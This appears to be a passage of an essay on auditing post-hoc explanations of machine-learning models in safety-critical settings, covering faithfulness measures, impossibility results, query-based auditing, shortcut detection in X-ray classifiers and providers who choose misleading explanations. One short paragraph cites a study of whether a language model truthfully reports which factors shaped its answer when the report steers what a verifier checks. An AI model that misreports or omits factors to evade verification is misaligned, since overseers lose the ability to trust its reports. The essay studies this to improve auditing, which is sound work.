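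- Infidelity is the average of ( φ · I − (s(x) − s(x − I)) )² over random changes I to the input. It compares the change that the attributions φ predict with the change that occurs. Lower is better.
- Sufficiency is s(x) minus the score when the model gets only the inputs that the explanation names. Lower is better.
- Comprehensiveness is s(x) minus the score when the model gets everything except those inputs. Higher is better.

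A car is designed to brake if either its radar or its camera detects an obstacle. Both detect one, and the explanation is "it braked because of the radar". The car would still brake with the radar alone, so the explanation has a perfect sufficiency score of 0. It would also still brake without the radar, so the comprehensiveness score is 0 too, the same as for an explanation that named an irrelevant component. The explanation is faithful if "because of the radar" means that the radar was enough, but not if it means that the radar was necessary.

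Shanklin and colleagues prove that any two of these measures can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. They conclude that choosing a measure is not a neutral technical decision. An auditor has to justify their interpretation of what the explanation claims, which comparisons they use to test it, and how they combine the results. Many measures average over inputs, which may suit a bank that explains thousands of refusals. But an investigator needs the explanation of a particular crash to be right, and a good average can hide a few unusual inputs on which the explanation is badly wrong.

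Rawal and colleagues argue that many measures alter the inputs in much the same way as LIME and SHAP do, so they may give high scores to explanations just because they come from a similar calculation. Their alternative, AXE, uses only real data. It takes the inputs that an explanation ranks highest, finds the cases most similar in those inputs alone, and checks whether the model's outputs for those cases predict its output for the case being explained.

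The same 2025 paper tests AXE on a "Rashomon set", a group of models that make similar predictions. Rawal, Delaney and colleagues (2026) present that experiment again in a shorter paper, *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set*. The models decided by race or gender on realistic inputs, but the researchers had altered them to behave differently on the artificial inputs that LIME and SHAP generate. The researchers wrote explanations by hand, some naming the feature the model used and others an irrelevant one. Across ten combinations of model and dataset, from credit and criminal justice, AXE always scored the true explanations higher. A measure that alters the supposedly important inputs failed in three of the ten, and one that alters the supposedly unimportant inputs failed in seven.

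This is a good result, but it covers only one kind of manipulation. AXE could not tell x₁ from its copy x₂ in Janzing's example, because each predicts the output perfectly. It also relies on similar cases in the data, and accidents often happen in situations that the data hardly cover.

A more direct check is to change something inside the model and see whether the effect matches the explanation. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) reports such a check for 116 internal features of a language model. SHAP's ranking of the features by importance correlated only weakly with their measured effects, at about 0.26. For which way each feature pushed the output, the correlation was close to zero.

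### Randomised models and conflicting methods

Adebayo and colleagues examined whether saliency maps depend on the trained model at all. In one test, they replaced a network's learned weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output backwards, and compared the new maps with the originals. In the other, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a network to more than 95% accuracy on the shuffled labels. If a map explains what a network has learned, both changes should alter it considerably.

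Plain gradients passed, and so did GradCAM, which uses gradients at the network's last convolutional layer. The maps from guided backpropagation, which discards negative values as it traces the gradient back through the network, hardly changed when the weights became random. They looked much like the output of an edge detector, which finds outlines without any training. With integrated gradients, the scores changed sign so much that their correlation with the originals fell to about zero. The outline of a bird still remained visible after several blocks of the network had random weights, so someone judging by eye could have accepted the map as an explanation.

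*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the results of these tests depend on the images. Guided backpropagation also passed on tasks built so that only one of several objects determines the label. A failure is therefore a reason to suspect a method, but it does not prove the method useless. Passing is even weaker evidence, because a map can depend on the model and still misrepresent it.

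Methods that are faithful in the same sense should roughly agree. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, compared LIME, a version of SHAP and four gradient methods on four datasets. They measured, for example, how many of the top features two explanations shared and whether these had the same order and sign. For a neural network trained on criminal-justice data, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the features in partly opposite orders for several defendants. On news texts, most pairs gave fewer than a tenth of the top words the same rank. On images divided into large regions, LIME and SHAP agreed closely, with a rank correlation of about 0.9, but integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, compared pixel by pixel, had a correlation of only 0.001.

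Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists, 21 of whom had encountered such disagreements at work. In 86% of responses to a separate online study, people either used arbitrary rules, such as picking a favourite method, or didn't know how to resolve the disagreement. An audited party that runs six methods can therefore submit whichever result it likes best, even without meaning to mislead anyone. But disagreement alone doesn't show that any of the methods is wrong, because a gradient and a Shapley value measure different things, as we saw with the speed rule.

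Retraining a model can change the explanation even if the explanation method stays the same. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove that when inputs are strongly correlated, no ranking can reflect each trained model, remain stable under retraining and put every input in order all at once. They found unstable SHAP rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets. Their proof concerns overall rankings, not explanations of single decisions, but Janzing's example shows why retraining can matter. One training run might produce a model that uses x₁ and the next a model that uses x₂, and no test on real data would distinguish them until a sensor failed.

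### The impossibility theorem

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022; published in PNAS in 2024) proves a limit on what anyone can infer from attributions. The theorem applies to methods that are complete and linear, such as SHAP and integrated gradients. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output over a baseline. It is linear if, whenever a model is a sum of separate functions of each input, each input gets the attribution that its function would get alone.

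There are also two assumptions about the setting. First, the input of interest can vary continuously within a neighbourhood of the case in question, and the baseline includes values outside that neighbourhood. Second, the family of possible models is flexible enough to combine any behaviour inside the neighbourhood with a simple piecewise-linear shape outside it. Ordinary neural networks meet this second condition.

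Now suppose someone looks only at the attribution and tries to infer how the output responds to the input within the neighbourhood, for example whether it rises or falls. Let sensitivity be the chance of detecting a certain behaviour when it is present, and specificity the chance of ruling it out when it is absent, each for the least favourable model. The theorem states that

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

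which is no better than flipping a coin.

An example with a single input shows the idea of the proof. Two models determine how hard a car brakes. Between 70 and 74 mph, one brakes harder as speed rises and the other brakes more gently, but at 72 mph they brake equally hard. Completeness requires the attribution of speed at 72 mph to equal the model's output there minus its average output. An engineer can change what one model does at 30 mph until the two averages match, without changing its behavior between 70 and 74 mph. Both models then have the same attribution, so nobody can use it alone to tell which model is which. Linearity extends the argument to many inputs, because the engineer can use models that depend on only one of them.

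This is a worst-case result and may not apply to the networks that people actually train, so Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments on five tabular and three image datasets. They trained ten networks on each and used the explanations to predict whether raising an input would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the input at all. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost every case. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but on images every method was near chance.

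Neither these experiments nor those of Krishna and Adebayo involved a safety-critical system. I expect the problems to be at least as bad in such systems, because cars and aircraft often rely on images, which have many features, and Krishna and colleagues found more disagreement as the number of features grew.

Bilodeau and colleagues suggest running the model many times on slightly different inputs. Suppose the output can't change faster than the input, and the auditor wants to know whether a 5% change in an input can move the output by more than 1%. By their formula, five random trials detect this with about 92% probability for a single input. Detecting it for ten inputs at once takes roughly 20,000 trials, and the number grows exponentially with the number of inputs. Running 20,000 trials is feasible in software but not with cars on a test track.

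### Which audit questions the methods can answer

Defenders of attribution reply that these results come from misusing the methods. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, argue that it usually makes no sense to ask which of two conflicting explanations is correct until someone states the assumptions behind them. Each method assumes answers to questions such as "compared to what?", "which neighbourhood is local?" and "what does it mean for a feature to be absent?". They propose a ten-item checklist for reporting these choices. Caraker and colleagues likewise say that SHAP correctly computes Shapley values for each model.

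This reply seems right to me, and it makes the methods usable in an audit if the auditor starts from the question.

| Method | What it measures | A suitable audit question |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Effect of a very small change in an input | Could slight sensor noise move this output? |
| LIME | Average trend in a chosen neighbourhood | How does the braking score vary between 60 and 80 mph? |
| SHAP, correlation broken | Each input's share of the difference from a baseline | Does the model read this input at all? |
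| SHAP, correlation respected | What each input reveals about the output | Does the output follow a characteristic that the model does not read directly? |
| Counterfactual | Nearest input with a different decision | How close was the car to braking? |
| Anchor | Conditions under which the decision nearly always holds | In which part of the operating domain does the car behave like this? |

SHAP with the correlation broken can show that a model reads an input, but not that it ignores one. If the model ignores an input, the input's SHAP value is exactly 0, so a value clearly different from 0 shows that the model reads it. But an input the model reads can also have a value of 0, because positive and negative contributions can cancel out.

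People most often use attributions to ask what the model would have done if an input had been different, and the defence is weaker for that question. The theorem rules out inferring the answer from SHAP or integrated gradients. An auditor can better check whether the backup speed sensor works by giving the model two readings that disagree and seeing which one its output follows.

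## Do explanations help an auditor when everyone is honest?

An auditor doesn't need explanations to test a model with two inputs that differ in one respect, such as two conflicting speed readings. But explanations might reduce the number of tests the auditor has to run, or suggest which ones to run first. *XAudit* (Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri, 2022) calculates how many tests explanations can save if the audited party answers truthfully. Most of the evidence on whether explanations suggest the right tests comes from experiments with images, many of them medical.

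### Auditing by query

In XAudit, a company keeps its model h confidential. The auditor knows what type of model it is, for example a linear classifier or a decision tree, but not its parameters. The two sides agree on an explanation method in advance. In each round, the auditor submits an input and the company returns the model's decision with an explanation. The auditor then either submits another input or stops and gives a yes-or-no verdict.

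The verdict has to concern a testable property. A property is testable if any two models that give the same output for every input either both have it or both lack it. For example, whether a car's software brakes for a stationary vehicle at 72 mph is testable. Two networks with different training data could behave identically, so whether the developers trained the software on night-time images isn't testable. Ford's reasons for the 65 mph rule aren't testable either.

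Yadav and colleagues study feature sensitivity. They consider all pairs of inputs that differ only in one feature of interest. A pair is responsive if the model decides differently for its two inputs, and the score s(h) is the share of pairs that are responsive. The feature is sensitive if at least one pair is responsive. In lending, the usual worry is that a feature such as a postcode influences decisions when it should not. In a car, a missing influence can also be a fault, since braking software that never responds to the backup speed sensor has no working backup.

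An (ε, δ)-auditor is a procedure that meets two conditions for every model of the agreed type:

- If s(h) > ε, it answers yes with probability at least 1 − δ.
- If s(h) = 0, it always answers no.

So ε is the largest sensitivity the auditor is prepared to miss, and δ is the accepted risk of missing a larger one. The audit does not guarantee either result when the sensitivity is between 0 and ε.

### The cost of random testing

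Without explanations, the auditor can try random pairs until one is responsive or the budget runs out. If a share p of all pairs is responsive, the chance that n random pairs all miss is (1 − p)ⁿ. For 95% confidence this has to be at most 0.05, which means

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p)

An auditor needs 299 pairs, or 598 queries, if p = 1%, and about 3 million pairs if p is one in a million. One who stops after 299 pairs has a 0.03% chance of noticing a sensitivity that rare.

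A bank's auditor might reasonably ignore a postcode that changes one decision in a million. In emergency braking, that one case could be a combination of speed, darkness and sensor failure that kills someone. The definitions for credit also work for safety, but the usual ε does not. The score also counts all pairs equally, however severe the consequences. Testing three million pairs would require a realistic simulator.

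### What explanations save

A linear classifier decides by the sign of w · x + b, where w contains one weight per feature. A feature is sensitive exactly when its weight is nonzero. XAudit uses the counterfactual x′ nearest to x in straight-line distance. The shortest path from x to the flat decision boundary is perpendicular to it, and so is w. The difference x − x′ is therefore a multiple of w, so the auditor can tell from a single query which weights are zero.

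Take w = (2, 0, −1), b = −1 and x = (1, 5, 0). The score w · x + b is 1 and the squared length of w is 5, so the nearest boundary point is

x − (1/5) w = (1, 5, 0) − (0.4, 0, −0.2) = (0.6, 5, 0.2)

The counterfactual lies just beyond the decision boundary. The auditor doesn't know the weights w, but can see that features 1 and 3 changed and feature 2 did not, so the classifier does not use feature 2. Random testing could not have proved this with any finite number of pairs.

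The explanation depends on the choice of distance. Suppose the company's software instead minimises the sum of the absolute changes, which tends to produce explanations that alter few features and are easier to read. The nearest boundary point is then (0.5, 5, 0), which leaves feature 3 unchanged even though the classifier uses it.

One counterfactual also reveals the relative weight of every feature, which is the kind of information Dun & Bradstreet Austria called a trade secret. Yadav and colleagues suggest that cryptographic proofs might eventually let a company answer an auditor without disclosing the model.

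Anchors are much less useful in the worst case. For a classifier with b = 0, a company could truthfully answer that every positive multiple of x gets the same decision as x. This is true of any such classifier, so the auditor learns only the decision on x. The number of queries then grows roughly as d log(1/ε) for d features, about the same as for learning the classifier without explanations. More typical anchors helped in an experiment. Each anchor was a box around the query, and the auditor used up to 30 points from it as extra examples with known decisions. On an income dataset, the auditor estimated the weights more accurately with fewer than half as many queries.

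For a decision tree, the explanation is the path from the root to the final decision. If the feature of interest is on the path, the auditor stops and answers yes. If not, the auditor changes a value that the path depends on, to get into a branch nobody has explored yet. In the worst case this covers the whole tree, so the number of queries grows linearly with the number of nodes. (The method needs a tree without redundant splits. Otherwise a tree can check a feature and reach the same decision either way.)

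Yadav and colleagues ran this procedure 1,000 times on each of several trees and compared it with random testing. Three of their results show the range:

| Dataset and feature | Nodes in the tree | Average queries with paths | Average queries at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income, gender | 188 | 11 | 248 |
| Credit default, sex | 1,030 | 54 | 905 |
| Forest cover, wilderness area | 4,196 | 2 | 9 |

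Paths helped the auditor most where random testing was slow, which is encouraging for finding rare faults. But these trees all used the feature in question, so the averages measure only how quickly an auditor finds a sensitivity that exists. The auditor still has to explore the whole tree to conclude that there is no sensitivity.

### Why one counterfactual is not enough for a neural network

The one-query result depends on the boundary being flat everywhere. Add a single term to the example, so that the score becomes

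2x₁ − x₃ − 1 + 2 max(0, x₂ − 8)

Many neural networks consist largely of units like this last term, which output 0 until their input passes a threshold. At x = (1, 5, 0) the term is 0, so the nearest boundary point is still (0.6, 5, 0.2) and feature 2 still appears unused. But changing feature 2 from 5 to 9 in the input (0, 5, 0) raises the score from −1 to +1, which reverses the decision. A counterfactual describes the boundary near one point, so in a large network with many such units it may give no information about the rest of the boundary.

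The counterfactual is also harder to obtain. Yadav and colleagues note that finding it means finding the closest adversarial example (an input altered just enough to fool the model), and that checking that no closer one exists can be computationally hard. Their general strategy is to keep a list of all models consistent with the answers so far and choose the query that shrinks it most. Their guarantee covers a finite list of candidate models, and for a deep network the list would be far too long to work through.

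Another, more practical difficulty is that the auditor in XAudit starts with a feature of interest. Yadav and colleagues give the example of an auditor who suspects that a lung-cancer model responds to pen markings on X-rays. A pen marking is a pattern spread over many pixels, and someone has to think of it before building pairs of images that differ only in that marking.

### X-ray classifiers that relied on markers

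Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, several research groups reported neural networks that detected the disease accurately in chest X-rays. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, retrained a network the same way. Its training data combined negative images from one US hospital with a few hundred positive images, mostly cropped from scientific publications. Any systematic difference between the two sources therefore also separated the positive images from the negative ones.

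The network did very well on held-out images from the same sources but lost half of its predictive performance on X-rays from hospitals around Valencia, Spain. Training on the Spanish data and testing on the original set produced a similar gap. Simpler models did no better, and the gap remained when the researchers counted only patients whose X-rays showed signs of the disease, according to a radiologist.

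*The pitfalls of using open data to develop deep learning solutions* (2021) reports the same pattern for published COVID-19 models. All of them had an area under the curve (AUC) above 0.93 for every class on their own test data, but their performance fell steeply on external data. The AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so random guessing gives 0.5.

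These tests showed that something was wrong but not what. DeGrave and colleagues then computed saliency maps. Some highlighted the lungs, but many highlighted laterality markers, the letters that label the patient's left or right side, and others highlighted arrows, image edges or the diaphragm. To check whether the markers affected the predictions, they swapped them between a positive and a negative image. The predicted odds of COVID-19 rose about a million-fold for the negative image and fell by a factor of nearly 300 for the positive one. As a control, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size in each image. Only four of these swaps had a larger effect than the marker swap for the negative image, and none did for the positive one.

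DeGrave and colleagues conclude that explainable AI should be a prerequisite for clinical use. Their best argument is that external tests can miss shortcuts. Networks could recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam at new hospitals as well as at the old ones. If either feature correlates with the disease in both places, a model that relies on it will pass the external test.

Still, the maps came fairly late in this investigation. The researchers already suspected shortcuts because of how other groups had assembled the data, according to the Allen School (2021), their department at the University of Washington. The accuracy test supported the suspicion, the maps suggested which shortcuts to examine, and the swap proved it. Janizek also warned that a model might appear to behave well on a handful of X-rays and that problems become clear only over many. He and his colleagues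 thought clinical use of these models was rare or nonexistent, so the shortcuts probably harmed few patients.

### Cues that nobody suspects

The swap was necessary because a highlighted marker doesn't prove that a model relies on it. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) trained networks to tell cats from dogs on three versions of the same photos. In one version, a translucent watermark appeared on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats. In another it appeared on half of each, and in the last it was absent. The watermark predicted the label only in the first version, and the AUC of the networks trained on that version fell from 0.92 to 0.79 when the watermark stopped being informative.

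Yet five attribution methods highlighted the watermark in test images for all three groups, including the networks that had never seen one in training. The presence of a watermark in the image explained over 45% of the variation in the importance assigned to that area, while the training data explained at most 3%. The methods seem to respond mainly to sharp edges. An auditor with only the maps would have concluded that all three groups of networks relied on the watermark, when only one did.

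The opposite error is to miss a cue that the model uses. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) trained networks on hand X-rays, knee X-rays and dog photos. They added an artificial cue (a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background) to images of one class. They called a model faulty only if adding the cue to other images switched its prediction to that class for over 85% of them.

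When the researchers knew the cue and supplied images containing it, the attribution maps mostly picked out the tag and the stripes but did not reliably reveal the blur. Maps of images without the cue did not expose the faulty models. The maps also produced false alarms: maps of sound models often highlighted a tag that the models did not use.

They then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Some participants got a warning about possible misleading cues. Besides SmoothGrad, the study tested TCAV, which measures how much a prediction depends on a concept the user defines in advance, and a method that ranks the most influential training images. The median ratings were as follows.

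| Shown to participants | Faulty model, no warning | Faulty model, warning | Sound model, no warning | Sound model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| SmoothGrad | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| TCAV | 3 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that no method was effective without the warning, since a median of 3 is not a rejection. This somewhat understates the effect of the explanations, because people who saw only predictions would have recommended the faulty model, and each kind of explanation made people significantly more hesitant. But an auditor has to say what is wrong, so doubt without a reason is of limited use. Only people who had both the warning and TCAV rejected the faulty model, and someone has to name the suspected concept before TCAV can test for it.

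*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues more favourably that some post-hoc explanations may reveal unknown cues. Like Adebayo and colleagues, it compares explanations from models that rely on a cue with those from models that don't. But an auditor normally has only one model, with no version free of the cue to compare it with.

### Maps as a warning about single decisions

Even if a saliency map can't identify a shortcut, it might show that a particular decision is suspect because the model relied on the wrong part of the image. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria, 2026) tested this on 303,768 decisions for each of two networks. The X-rays came from the hospital that supplied the training data, from Stanford and from two hospitals in Hanoi. Between 47% and 66% of the networks' reported findings were false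 alarms, depending on the network and the site, so a working warning would have been valuable.

For each decision, the researchers measured how strongly the map concentrated on the chest. Adding this measure to an error detector based on the model's own confidence never improved the detector's AUC by more than about 0.01. For one network, after accounting for confidence, maps concentrated on the chest went with slightly more errors at the training hospital but fewer in Hanoi. An auditor who had learned at the training hospital which maps to trust would therefore have misjudged maps in Hanoi.

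A radiologist might notice aspects of a map other than its concentration on the chest. But an ordinary test at the new site, Stanford, was enough to find a much larger problem. The same network's detection rate for fluid in the lungs fell from 42% to under 1%, because the threshold set at the first hospital didn't suit Stanford's images.

### People with and without explanations

Recent experiments suggest that people often interpret explanations too charitably. The closest to a safety setting is *When more precision is worse* (Müller and Klausing, 2026), on judging pictures of railway trespassers. Müller and Klausing showed 59 participants pictures of people near railway tracks, each with a simulated AI's verdict of "dangerous" or "not dangerous". The explanation was five other pictures that supposedly activated the AI in a similar way. If all five had the same background as the original,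 this implied that the AI was using the background, which had nothing to do with the danger.

An instruction video had told participants that overly similar pictures raise doubts about whether the AI would recognise other situations. They still rated the AI about the same whether the background stayed constant (55.0 out of 100) or varied (53.6). Only 5 of the 59 clearly preferred varied backgrounds, and 14 preferred constant ones. They gave higher ratings when the pictures kept a relevant feature, the person's distance from the tracks, the same. So they could read the explanations, but most did not treat reliance on an irrelevant feature as a fault.

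*"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models* (Correll, Havens and Nourani, 2026) studied a model that predicted that Black men would fail the US bar exam and everyone else would pass. It was 93.7% accurate, slightly worse than predicting that everyone passes. All 83 participants saw candidates' profiles and the model's predictions. One group saw nothing else, a second also saw the model's accuracy statistics, and a third saw those statistics as well as charts and similar past candidates. All of this information was correct, but none of it showed how the model decided.

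The group with the most information agreed with the model 83% of the time, compared with 70% for the others, and was more likely to follow it when it was wrong. In the group with the least information, 12 of 28 people noticed a possible problem with race or gender, a higher share than in either of the other groups. Nobody worked out the rule. The researchers chose the extra material to be useless, so the result doesn't count against good explanations, but it does suggest that an auditor should be wary of a large file of accurate charts, even from an honest company. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) likewise reports, for a different task, that people were worse at predicting a classifier's decisions with uninformative explanations than with none.

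The participants in the railway and bar-exam studies were volunteers from a university pool and online workers, not professional auditors. Professionals have more time and could run their own tests, which these participants could not. The ability to run tests may be the more important difference, since DeGrave and colleagues also needed an experiment to confirm what their maps suggested.

### When an explanation directs the search

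An explanation is useful for a search if it points to something the auditor can change, and if the model's response to that change could disprove the suspicion. "The marker matters" meets both conditions. A map that highlights the lungs meets neither, and mainly gives the auditor a reason to stop looking, unless the auditor tests it, for example by covering the lungs and checking whether the diagnosis changes.

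Existing data can sometimes provide the test. *UNMASK* (2026) describes a method for text classifiers that looks for examples where a suspicious cue is present but the correct label contradicts it. If the model still predicts the label associated with the cue unusually often, the method then tests the cue with counterfactuals. This screening would have been little use for the original COVID-19 data, because the positive and negative images came from different sources and hardly any negative image would have carried the positive source's markers. DeGrave and colleagues had to create such images by swapping the markers.

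The effect of model type is clearest with rare faults. Suppose braking software reads the backup speed sensor only when the main sensor reports a fault, which happens in one random input in a million. Random testing would need about 3 million pairs to discover whether the backup has any effect. If the software is a decision tree, the path for an ordinary decision may include a check that the main sensor is working. The auditor can change the answer from "yes" to "no" and find the backup within a few queries. If the software is a neural network, a saliency map of the same decision may show no trace of the backup. The auditor then has to get the idea of testing a sensor fault from somewhere else, perhaps an engineer's list of component failures or an earlier accident.

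## Can an auditor trust explanations supplied by the audited party?

The savings in XAudit depend on the company answering truthfully. A company facing a recall or a lawsuit may prefer not to, and it usually controls the model, the explanation software and the data both use. It may not even have to lie. As the speed rule showed, several explanations of one decision can all be correct by their own definitions, and the company can choose between them.

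### Cooperative and adversarial settings

*Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes two settings in which people ask for explanations. In a cooperative setting, everyone involved has the same goal, as when a company develops skin-cancer software together with the doctors who will use it. In an adversarial setting, the provider and the recipient of the explanation have opposing interests. For example, a bank that refuses a loan knows that the applicant may use the explanation to contest the refusal, so it has an incentive to give one that is hard to contest.

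They argue that a complicated model generally has no single true reason for a decision, which leaves the provider free to influence the explanation in four ways:

- The method. Four methods gave markedly different attributions for the same person and the same income-prediction model.
- Its parameters, such as the spread of LIME's variations or the distance that a counterfactual minimises. On a German credit dataset, more than 100 different counterfactuals existed for each person.
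- The reference data. The SHAP value of speed in the speed rule was −0.8 with one baseline and −0.3 with another.
- The exact shape of the model's decision boundary. On a diabetes dataset, a linear regression and a random forest agreed on 94% of predictions, but their SHAP values could differ even where they agreed.

Choosing one accurate model over another also affects the explanations, and an auditor can hardly object to that choice. Researchers have deliberately produced misleading explanations in experiments, but even without such deception, ordinary design decisions give the provider enough freedom to influence the explanations.

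The argument is about post-hoc explanations. Ford had much less freedom when it reported that detection confidence stayed at 0 in Philadelphia, because the car stored that value during the crash.

### Accident inquiries and certification

Neither an accident inquiry nor a certification fits entirely into one setting. Bordt and colleagues point out that a provider has a reason to give correct explanations if the exchange is long-running and others can test them, because it would lose their trust by giving a false one. In a one-off exchange, it may have no such reason.

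Certification is closer to the long exchange. An aircraft manufacturer will probably need EASA's approval again, and neither wants an aircraft to crash. They may still disagree about cost, delay and how much evidence is enough. The incentive to be honest also depends on false explanations being discovered, which could take years if a fault appears once in a million flights.

An accident inquiry is usually more adversarial. The manufacturer may want to find the fault as much as the investigators do, but its explanation can also affect recalls, sales and compensation. Ford decrypted driver-monitoring data for the NTSB, while Tesla redacted the reasons its cars had stopped in live lanes. The skin-cancer company and the doctors are on the same side, but that can change if the software misses a melanoma and the patient sues. This is another reason for auditors to prefer documents from before the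 release, when the company had less to defend.

### Testing the explanation or the decision

To check whether an explanation reflects the model at all, an auditor must at least be able to submit inputs and see the outputs. Bordt and colleagues argue that an auditor with this access no longer needs the explanation. Someone who can test what the car would do at 55 mph can look for dangerous decisions directly, using tests they design themselves. The company, by contrast, has no incentive to choose explanations that reveal its faults. In their view, access to the source code and training data does not change this. The auditor could then confirm that the company ran its explanation method properly, but not that it gave the "correct" explanation, because no such explanation exists.

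This argument is convincing for faults that an auditor would find anyway, but it may go too far for rare ones. One run of the software can refute a claim such as "At 55 mph, the car would have braked", and a false claim is itself a finding. A company's account of its decision tree might also reveal a sensor check that the auditor had not thought to test. An auditor can safely add tests to the plan based on the company's explanations, but should not remove any because of them.

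*How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (2026) studies when truthful reporting remains a language model's best choice if its report affects which factors a verifier checks. The model reports how much each factor influenced its answer, and the verifier replaces factors to see whether the answer changes. Similarly, if an auditor tests only the inputs that a company names, the company can gain by leaving one out.

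Tests of decisions have a similar weakness when the company runs the model and passes on the results. One of the audit tasks in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) is to tell whether a developer reported the model's real response to a query or its response to a different input.

### Checking explanations against random cases

Customers, crash victims and campaign groups usually can't test a system on inputs of their choice. But they can pool the decisions and explanations they have received and check whether these are consistent. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024), in *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, calculate how many cases this check requires.

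In this framework, the explanation of a case x consists of a region R around x and a simple classifier g that is supposed to reproduce the decisions of the model f inside R. For an anchor, R is a box and g returns the same decision everywhere in it. For gradients and LIME, R is roughly a ball and g is a linear classifier. SHAP does not fit the framework, because it is unclear which region a Shapley value describes.

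The local loss is the share of cases in the region for which the explanation predicts the wrong decision:

L(x) = P( g(x′) ≠ f(x′) given that x′ is in R )

where x′ is a random case. The auditor chooses a threshold γ, for example 0.1, and estimates the share of explanations whose local loss is at least γ. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prefer this to an average because an average could not distinguish a few terrible explanations from many mediocre ones. In a safety audit, the few terrible ones may be the most important.

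The locality λ is the lowest probability, across all explanations, that a random case falls in an explanation's region. Suppose a car company explains the decision at 72 mph with the anchor "speed above 65 mph", and 20% of everyday driving is that fast. Then one random case in five tests the explanation. If the anchor also requires darkness, rain and a stationary vehicle ahead, perhaps one case in a million tests it.

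### The two bounds

The lower bound holds for any auditing procedure and almost any distribution of cases. For each λ there are a model and a set of anchor-like explanations with that locality for which the procedure gives an inaccurate estimate at least a third of the time, if the number of cases is no more than

c₀ / ( ε λ^(1 − c₁ε) )

Here c₀ and c₁ are constants, and ε is the larger of ε₁, the tolerance for the threshold γ, and ε₂, the tolerance for the estimated share. When ε is small, the number of cases grows almost in proportion to 1/λ.

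An auditor may not be able to get around this by combining a little evidence from each of many regions. In a simplified example, Company A's explanations are wrong for half of the cases in every region, while Company B's are always right in half of the regions and always wrong in the other half. With γ = 0.1, all of A's explanations are bad but only half of B's are. If the auditor has just one case from each region, about half of the cases contradict the explanation for either company, so the auditor can't tell A from B. Two cases from the same region would help, because for B they always give the same result. The proof constructs pairs of models that remain indistinguishable even with many cases per region, and the number rises as the auditor demands more precision.

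The upper bound comes from a simple procedure. The auditor divides the cases into two groups. For each explanation in the first group, the auditor takes the cases from the second group that fall in its region and counts how many contradict it. Apart from constants and logarithms, the procedure needs at most

1/ε₂² + 1/(λ γ² ε₁²)

cases. With γ and ε₁ both at 0.1, the second term is 50,000 if λ is 0.2, and 10 billion if λ is one in a million.

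### Three spheres

Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg then ask how small λ is for common methods. In their example, every case lies on one of three concentric spheres in d dimensions, where d is the number of inputs. The model gives one answer on the inner and outer spheres and the opposite answer on the middle one. The explanation is for a point on the outer sphere. As with gradients, it consists of a ball around that point and a linear classifier.

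A large ball contains curved pieces of several spheres, which a flat boundary can't separate, and a ball small enough for a flat boundary to work contains hardly any cases. The proof shows that either the local loss is at least 1/6 or the probability of landing in the region is at most 3^(1−d), so λ is at most 3^(1−d) too.

With two inputs, that limit is one in three. With 20 inputs, it is 1/3¹⁹, so the auditor needs, on average, at least about 1.2 billion random cases before one falls in the region. A car that recorded one case per second would take about 37 years to collect that many, and a thousand cars would take about two weeks. With 40 inputs, even a million cars would need more than 100,000 years. A camera image has far more than 40 inputs.

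The lower bound applies to explanations that give a constant answer within a box, while the spheres example uses a linear classifier within a ball, so the two do not combine into a single theorem about gradients. The figure of 1.2 billion comes directly from the size of the region. The spheres are an artificial dataset, but Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg argue that saliency maps are at least as local, because a map made for one image is hardly ever accurate for another.

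The problem doesn't always arise when the data has few inputs. Anchors for such data often cover large regions, as "speed above 65 mph" does, so an auditor can check them with an ordinary number of cases. But accidents tend to happen in rare conditions, and an explanation that applies only to those conditions covers a small region even if the model has just five inputs.

All of this assumes that the auditor can't choose the cases. An engineer with a copy of the software could generate a thousand inputs inside the region within seconds. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg therefore see giving auditors more access to the model as the only way forward. They also stress that consistency is a minimum requirement, since an explanation can match the model's decisions in its region and still mislead people in other ways.

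### Fixing the method in advance

If a regulator prescribes the explanation method, its parameters and the reference data before anyone has seen the results, the company loses three of its four free choices and can still choose only which model to train.

Hinns, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations*, recommend a detailed specification. It should include the random seeds, which determine the results of methods that involve chance, and the rule for ranking explanations. It should also state the computing budget as a number of model evaluations, because a time limit gives different results on different hardware. They would like each industry to agree on a standard.

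A standard method can still be a bad one. If a regulator had prescribed LIME with a spread of 2 mph for braking decisions, every manufacturer with a rule like Ford's that applied the method correctly would report that speed hardly mattered at 72 mph. Investigators therefore also need to be free to use other methods, particularly after an accident that nobody expected when the standard was written.

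### Detecting selected counterfactuals

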